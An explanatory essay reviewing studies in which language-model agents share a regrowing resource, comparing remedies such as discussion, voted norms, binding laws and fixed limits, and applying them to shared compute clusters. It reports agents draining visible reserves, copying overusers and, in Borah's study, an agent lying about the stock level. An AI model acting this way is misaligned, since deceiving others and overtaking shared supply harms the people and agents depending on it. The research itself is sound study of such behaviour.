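Without a central authority, people usually protect a commons through norms and punishment. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) tested both with agents harvesting from a shared pool that regrew logistically. The agents weren't told how their harvests affected later payoffs. After each harvest, they could give up some of their own payoff to punish another agent, see how a few others had done, and propose and vote on a norm in plain language. A run ended when the pool collapsed, an agent starved or 50 rounds had passed.

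Rehm's agents could also pass binding laws. They wrote each law as a short program, such as a catch limit with a penalty for exceeding it. If a majority approved the law, the program ran automatically every round. In Borah's study, some games gave one agent an advantage by letting it act last. That agent had the same $30 limit as the others in one version and no limit in another.

| Remedy | Result | Reservation |
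|---|---|---|
| Discussion | Without it, overuse in GovSim rose by about 22% | With it, nearly half of Rehm's groups still lost members or the whole pool when fish were plentiful |
| Visible stock level | The energy agents saw the reserve and still drained it | No test hid the level completely |
| A voted norm | Survival of 27.1 rounds, against 16.2 with neither a norm nor information about others' results | GPT-4o lasted only 16.7 rounds with it |
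| Information about others' results | 17.6 rounds | Agents may copy whoever is overusing the pool |
| Binding laws | 75% of runs with plentiful fish lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving, against 52.5% without laws | No clear gain when fish were scarce |
| Peer punishment | Simple rule-following programs overused the pool sooner once punishment stopped | Gupta and colleagues did not test its effect on language models separately |
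| A fixed limit on the strongest agent | GPT-5 groups survived every run with the limit and none without it | Other models did badly even with the limit |

A norm seems to help more than information about who is doing well. Judging from Gupta and colleagues' averages, groups with both lasted about 23 rounds, fewer than groups with the norm alone. This fits the result from the large groups, where selfish strategies spread because agents copied successful users.

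A visible stock level is useful only if it is accurate and agents know how much they can safely take. Borah also let the unlimited agent tell the others a false stock level. GPT-4o's survival rate then fell from 100% to 60% and o3's from 40% to 20%, though with only five runs each. A dashboard should show both the amount left and the total that agents can safely take in the next period.

The evidence for binding laws is weaker than the rise to 75% suggests, because the difference could be due to chance after correcting for Rehm's six comparisons. Under severe scarcity, the lake could feed only four of the five agents. They often proposed removing members but nearly always voted such laws down. Only one run (2.5%) lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving, and in that run the group had removed four of its five members. Starting with a reserve of 100 units raised the share to 27.5%, nearly always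 with all five agents still present, though only three of the eight models benefited. On a cluster, the equivalent of removal is pausing someone's jobs, which users may accept more readily because it is far less drastic. Even so, deciding whose jobs to pause is easier before a shortage than during one.

A fixed limit needs the least cooperation, but it has to suit the pool. In the logistic example, a limit of 2.5 units for each of the four agents works when the pool holds 50 units but not when it holds 48, because the agents take 10 units and the pool regrows by slightly less. Limiting each agent to 5% of the current pool is safer. This also allows 2.5 units at 50, but the allowance falls as the pool shrinks, so the pool recovers. If four more agents join, each also taking 5%, the group takes 40% of the pool every round, which is more than the pool can regrow at any size. The limit should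 therefore apply to the total, and a program should divide that total among the users. Where nobody has the authority to set a limit, contracts and mediators can serve the same purpose.

### How much the games say about real clusters

None of these experiments involved GPUs or tokens, and there are good reasons to doubt that their numbers apply to shared compute. A cluster has a scheduler, jobs of different value and users who complain. Piatti and colleagues call their own scenarios simplified, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues describe their reserve as an abstraction chosen for measurement. The models' training data may also have included descriptions of the classic games, which is one reason Gupta and colleagues left the payoffs unstated.

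Such games are useful because they can isolate a cause. A real cluster might run short because of greed, a crashed job, a bad estimate or an outage at the provider. In the energy experiment, the growth rate changed while the prompt, demand and starting reserve stayed the same, so the change in growth must explain why the agents began to drain the reserve.

That supports only the narrow conclusion that agents told to look after only their own work may not cut back when supply stops keeping up with demand. It doesn't give a failure rate for any real team. A survival rate from one prompt is also a poor forecast for another, because small changes to a game can change the results a lot. In a separate test by Rehm, agents facing severe scarcity voted for their own removal 91% of the time after one added sentence about duty to the community, and 2.5% of the time after one about self-interest.

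A group could run a closer test on its own platform by giving several agents real work through a shared service. It could compare how much they use when heavy use reduces the next hour's allowance with how much they use when the allowance is fixed. If the agents can see the allowance fall and still use just as much, they are not taking later supply into account, and the group should enforce a limit rather than rely on instructions.
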